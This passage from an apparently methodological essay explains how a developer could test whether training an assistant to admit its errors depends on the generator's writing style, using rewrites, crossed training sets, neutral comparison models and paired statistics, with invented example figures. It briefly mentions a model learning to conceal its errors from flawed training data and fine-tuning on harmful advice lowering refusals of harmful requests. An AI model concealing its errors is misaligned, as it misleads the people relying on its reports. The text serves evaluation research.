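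If the gain is 30 points, then *c* = 60 − 30 = 30 and *r* = 47 − 30 = 17. Of the 22 points that separated the rewritten sets, 17 would come from residual cues and 5 from the difference in content. The outline might still preserve the generator's usual order or level of detail, and the writers might add new cues. Writing whole dialogues would also cost more than editing them.

### Rewriting by the original generator

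The generator tends to restore its own style, so the developer can use it as a control by having it reword O under the same instructions as the other rewriter. If the gain stays near 60 points after the generator's rewrite but falls to 40 after the other rewriter's, rewriting alone probably didn't cause the drop. If the gain falls to 40 in both cases, damage to the content is the more likely cause.

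The two rewriters must change about the same amount of text. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection* suggests that a model may make the fewest changes to text it wrote itself. If the generator replaced only a few words, a gain of 60 points would prove little.

Having the generator reword the human-written dialogues is more informative because it puts human situations into the style of the training data. Suppose the gain on these items is 38 points, compared with 18 for R(H). The situations are the same and a model reworded both versions, so the 20-point difference suggests that the assistant responds more to the generator's style than to the other rewriter's. The generator could also have made the errors more obvious, which the untrained assistant's answers would help to reveal.

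### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed another way to cancel a rewriter's unwanted changes in *RATE*. They studied how a particular feature of a text affects its score from a reward model, which scores responses during the training of other models. Having GPT-4o change the feature isn't enough, because GPT-4o also changes other things, such as typing errors.

In one test, Reber and colleagues used a feature that should not matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel. A review that began with "It" and was full of typing errors scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" but also corrected the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the rewrite so that it began with "It" again. This version also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites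 correctly shows no effect. As the researchers added more typing errors to the reviews that began with a vowel, the estimate from single rewrites became less accurate, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero.

The developer could have the rewriter turn R(O) back into the generator's style, using sample dialogues as a guide, and compare the gain on this version with the gain on R(O). Both versions have been through the rewriter, so details lost in the first rewrite are missing from both. The method assumes that the rewriter's other changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and that their effects are additive. A poor imitation of the generator would make the effect of style look too small. The cost is modest. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

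### Several rewriters

Repeating the four-set test with three unrelated rewriters shows whether the result depends on the choice of rewriter. Suppose rewriting changes the gain on human-written dialogues by −7, −1 and +6 points, while the estimates of *c* − *r* are 13, 12 and 15. The rewriters evidently have different side effects, but the calculation has removed most of them.

If the estimates were 2, 13 and 30 instead, the rewriters might have removed different amounts of the generator's style. In that case, a retrained source classifier should be least accurate on the items behind the estimate of 30. If it is equally accurate on all three versions, unequal side effects are a better explanation. Agreement between rewriters is weaker evidence if they share a side effect, such as making every user sound polite.

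### Crossing training and test wording

The developer can also train another copy of the assistant on rewritten dialogues and give both copies the same tests. The table shows invented gains in percentage points.

| Training dialogues | Gain on O | Gain on R(O) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 40 |
| Rewritten | 44 | 52 |

Each copy does better on the wording it was trained on. The average gain is 56 points when the wording matches and 42 when it doesn't, so matching adds 14. Damage to R(O) is an unlikely explanation, because the copy trained on rewritten dialogues does better on R(O) than on O.

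*Hubble* (2025) reports an experiment with part of this design. Two models trained on data that included paraphrased questions from the benchmark MMLU did not generalise to the original questions, but they did learn some personal facts from paraphrased biographies. Dispositions may generalise differently from knowledge of answers and facts, so the developer would still need to run the experiment on error reporting.

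Using the same items for both copies cancels differences in difficulty between items, but the copies may still differ in which kinds of text they do better on. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) addresses a similar problem in comparing two families of models on the same sentences. One family may do better on a certain author's prose for reasons unrelated to memorisation, so the paper compares the families within each book. The developer could likewise compare the two copies within each plot.

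The same rewriter worded the training dialogues and the test, so the 52 points in the bottom row are not evidence of disposition transfer. Using a different rewriter for the test would avoid this overlap. The rewritten training data may also have passed on some of the rewriter's traits, the problem that the neutral paraphraser addressed in experiments on subliminal learning.

### A comparison model trained on neutral text

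Fine-tuning on almost any text can alter a model's behaviour. Kaplan therefore compared models trained on harmful advice with copies trained on correct advice about the same medical questions. With reasoning on, one model refused 87% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 79% after training on correct advice and 62% after training on harmful advice. The 8-point fall after correct advice was about a third of the fall after harmful advice, but it was within the margin of error. When the same model answered without reasoning, training on correct advice reduced refusals by 31 points.

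For the error-reporting assistant, the generator would write 2,000 neutral dialogues with the same kinds of user, task and length. The assistant in these dialogues would make no errors, because dialogues with uncorrected errors would teach the model to conceal its errors. The developer would fine-tune a second copy of the model on these dialogues and use it in place of the untrained assistant when calculating *D*.

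Suppose the neutral copy reports 20% of the errors in O, compared with 10% for the untrained assistant. Then 10 of the 60 points came from training on the generator's text in general, and 50 from training on admissions. The 50 points can still include the effect of source cues, because only the error-reporting dialogues link the generator's style to admissions, and the neutral copy cannot learn that link without them.

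### Analysing the results item by item

Each item appears in two wordings, and both the trained and the untrained assistant answer it, so the developer can calculate the change in gain separately for every item *i*:

$$q_i=[T(x_i)-U(x_i)]-[T(R(x_i))-U(R(x_i))].$$

*T* and *U* are 1 if the trained or untrained assistant reports the error and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate of *c* − *r* is the average of *q* over the generator's items minus its average over the human-written ones. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance with other items, is

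$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{s_O^2}{n_O}+\frac{s_H^2}{n_H}},$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of *q* in each set and *n* is the number of items.

With 200 items in each set and a standard deviation of 0.7, the standard error is 7 points. The 95% interval around the estimate of 13 points runs from about −1 to 27, so even this fairly large effect could be due to chance. Treating the paired answers as unrelated would raise the standard error to about 8.3 points.

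Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as 2.8 standard errors, the size that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time. With 200 items, that is almost 20 points. Detecting a 13-point effect would take about 455 items in each set.

Pairing is possible only if the developer records which answers belong to which item. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that its researchers had kept the results for individual items but had not linked them across conditions, so they had to compare averages from three runs per condition.

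Averaging several answers to each item can also reveal much smaller differences. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that randomness in a model's answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. In Kaplan's experiments, the grading model contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability, so a better grader would have helped little.

Repeated answers and rewrites don't count as new items, however. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the factor by which related items increase the number needed:

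$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where *m* is the average number of related items in a group and $\rho$ is the correlation of their results. If the generator's 200 dialogues use 20 plots ten times each and $\rho$ is 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the 200 dialogues provide about as much information as 105 unrelated ones. The developer can allow for this by resampling whole plots when calculating intervals, as Kaplan did with questions and their paraphrases.

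Running the same assistant twice on the same items is a simple check on the analysis. The true difference is zero, so about 5% of the 95% intervals should exclude zero. In Kaplan's self-interest test, 2 of 40 intervals did. This check doesn't cover differences between training runs, so the developer should also repeat the fine-tuning with other random seeds.

### Why a non-significant difference does not show equality

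Suppose the gain on 200 of the generator's dialogues falls by only 2 points after rewriting. With a standard deviation of 0.7, the 90% interval runs from a rise of 6 points to a fall of 10. The difference is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a fall large enough to matter.

To claim that two results are equal for practical purposes, the developer has to declare a margin before the test, such as 5 points either way. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, recommends using two one-sided tests, one to rule out a fall larger than the margin and the other to rule out a rise larger than it. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval to lie within the margin.

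Such claims need many items. In one of Singh's comparisons, two compressed versions of a model differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems. Singh calculates that 2,730 problems would give an 80% chance of showing that the versions differ by less than 2 points, if the true difference is zero. That figure is too low because the formula allows for failure in only one of the two tests. With 2,730 problems, the chance is about 60%, and reaching 80% would take roughly 3,800. By the corrected calculation, the developer would need about 1,680 dialogues to show that rewriting changes the gain by less than 5 points.

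A difference can also be statistically significant but still lie within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, reports this for four models. Their scores in the two languages differed by at most 4.8 points, and the declared margin was 10.

Similar averages can hide changes in individual items. In Singh's comparison, the averages differed by 0.58 points, but 9.1% of the problems went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. Rewriting might similarly make the assistant stop reporting some errors and start reporting others. The developer should count changes in both directions and compare them with the changes between two runs on identical text, since some will occur by chance.

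Sun, Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a fidelity score, the share of questions on which an untrained model's result stays the same after an update. The score would be less useful for error reporting. If the untrained assistant reports only about 10% of errors, most of its results will stay the same even if the rewrites are poor.

### Patterns of results

The table uses invented gains, in percentage points. The conclusions assume enough items for narrow intervals. "About equal" means the developer has shown equality within a declared margin.

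| Result | Conclusion it permits | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| O 60, R(O) 40, H 25, R(H) 18 | Source cues in format and wording probably contributed, by about 13 points if effects add | Whether the other 22 points come from residual cues, content choice or a narrow disposition |
| O 60, R(O) 59, H 25, R(H) 24, with each pair about equal | The cues that this rewriter removes make little difference | Why the gain is much larger on the generator's dialogues |
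| O 60, R(O) 50, H 25, R(H) 15 | Rewriting lowers the gain in both sets, with no sign that removing source cues contributed | Whether unequal damage has hidden an effect of source cues |
| O 60, R(O) 58, H 25, R(H) 50 | The rewriter's style or clearer errors raise the gain on human situations, so the calculated 27 points are not a reliable estimate of source cues | Which of the two is responsible |
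| O 60, R(O) 20, H 3, R(H) 2 | Training has little effect on the human-written dialogues | How much of the 40-point fall is damage, since H has almost no gain to lose |
| All four about 60 | The gain extends to the human-written situations and doesn't depend noticeably on the wording tested | Behaviour in situations unlike those in either set |
| The gain on O falls after another model's rewrite but not after an equally heavy rewrite by the generator | Losing the generator's style is a better explanation than rewriting as such | Whether the other model did more damage to the content |
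| Each copy of the assistant does better on the wording it was trained on | Matching wording strengthens the behaviour | Whether the behaviour extends to new situations |
| The interval includes both zero and an effect large enough to matter | None about source cues | Everything the test was meant to settle, until there are more items |
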